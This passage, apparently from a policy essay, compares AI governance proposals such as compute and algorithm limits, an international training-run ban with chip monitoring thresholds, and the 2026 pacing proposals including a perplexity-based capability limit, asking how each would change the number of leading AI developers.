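Davidson would start by limiting chips instead of algorithms. Companies would build few new data centres, and AI would improve slowly through better software. Governments could easily add chips later, whereas persuading anyone to destroy chips already in use would be very hard. Fewer chips would also mean a slower race if governance collapsed. But software, unlike chips, leaks, so a hidden programme would benefit from each new algorithm. Models that improve through software may also be harder to understand than larger versions of today's. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer overall.

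If governments froze the world's stock of chips, the United States would keep most of them, and new companies could not buy enough to catch up. A limit on chips would therefore probably produce fewer official actors than Plan A, but a greater danger of unofficial ones.

Openness has its own risks. Readers of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* pointed out that people might use published methods to improve models they had already downloaded. Davidson adds that the authorities would keep a growing list of known but forbidden methods, and a cheater could use them all at once.

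Another reader doubted that regulators could control algorithms at all. The reader gave the example of an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its model "smoother" to use. By the time American officials suspect it also makes the model more capable, European and American companies have copied it, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a small change. The reader expected such rules to slow progress by at most a factor of two and to reward the countries that bent them most. If so, the ceiling would make actors appear equally advanced while the least careful one moved ahead.

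Some critics object to the new balance of power. Davidson fears that China would catch up on algorithms, and perhaps on chip technology, while the deal held, and could win the race that followed if it failed. He thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator, but that Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases this risk. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, relays the opposite worry, that China would never accept a deal that kept it behind and the United States would insist on staying ahead.

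In the story, little of importance happens in American law until the deal with China, but Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. A reader of the announcement thought that a government that believed in superintelligence would go further and take over the companies. Each country might then have only one actor, so the plan could produce many actors only by including many countries.

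### A ban that keeps the number down

Scher and colleagues propose a much stricter agreement, which would halt AI development before AI could automate AI research. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council that could later admit others. The council would be small so that fewer parties would have to agree to any rule change. Every country would have to follow the limits, and members could sanction those that refused or directly disrupt their AI programmes.

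The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so no company could legally train another like it. Companies could keep using existing models, so developers that already had a model like R1 could go on selling it, while those that didn't could not build one. Latecomers tend to resist this kind of freeze. No actor would reach the transformative level while the ban held, and the two countries that are ahead now would have the most power over the rules.

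To enforce the limit, inspectors would monitor any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about a week to reach the approval threshold and about two years to reach the ban.

Better algorithms would weaken these limits, as they would any fixed cap on compute, and a single invention could do so without warning. The proposal therefore bans some AI research as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues think the research ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Plan A would instead make that research public.

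The people proposing the ban expect it to last for decades if necessary, and they accept that the United States would give up its lead. Their plan leaves existing chips in use, so a country that broke the agreement might build superintelligence quickly. If governments decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more, which would give others much longer to intervene.

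A reader of *AI 2040* proposed that governments destroy many of the chips, the most advanced factories and the machines that equip them, so that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years. Kokotajlo replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a small hidden programme would matter more. A programme with 100,000 secret chips would be hopelessly outmatched in a world full of data centres, but it might be the only actor in a world that had given up advanced AI. The reader answered that chips wear out after about five years and that spies would probably discover the programme.

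In Brandt and Segal's survey of foreign-policy experts, 43% expected a binding international treaty to concentrate frontier AI capability. They could be right about a ban that keeps newcomers out, but a treaty like Plan A would aim for the opposite. A forecast of how a treaty will affect the number of actors is therefore of little use unless it specifies the treaty's terms.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

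American companies and officials made several less ambitious proposals in the second half of 2026. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on July 28. They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories include senior executives, and the tools are for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

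The statement does not itself slow anyone, so it leaves the lags unchanged. But its signatories accept that no lab can realistically slow down alone, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. If governments later used the tools to hold back only the most advanced developers, followers would catch up, including any outside the agreement. The American think tank IFP recommends that the US government and industry form a consortium to build and deploy verification technology.

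The voluntary audits in September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence could slow companies a little. If an audit delayed each new model by a month, companies that follow the Accord would stay in the same order. A Chinese company that does its own research would gain a month on them, but one that waits to copy American releases would have to wait a month longer. An American company that was losing ground could skip the audit.

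Altman and Brockman's proposal of November 30, which would let AI exceed human ability only in agreed steps, is closer to Plan A's ceiling. The company that reached a limit first would have to wait if its safeguards were not ready, giving the others time to catch up. But if each company could move on as soon as its own safeguards were good enough, a leader that was also ahead on safety could keep its lead. A Chinese company that did not join the agreement could overtake all the companies that did.

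Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman suggested defining the limits by perplexity, an idea from Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word or word fragment is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so the rule would set a minimum perplexity.

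Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with other companies on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a perplexity limit would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. A leader at the limit could keep improving its model this way without predicting text any better. Its followers would then reach the same perplexity and appear to have caught up, while the real gap stayed the same or grew.
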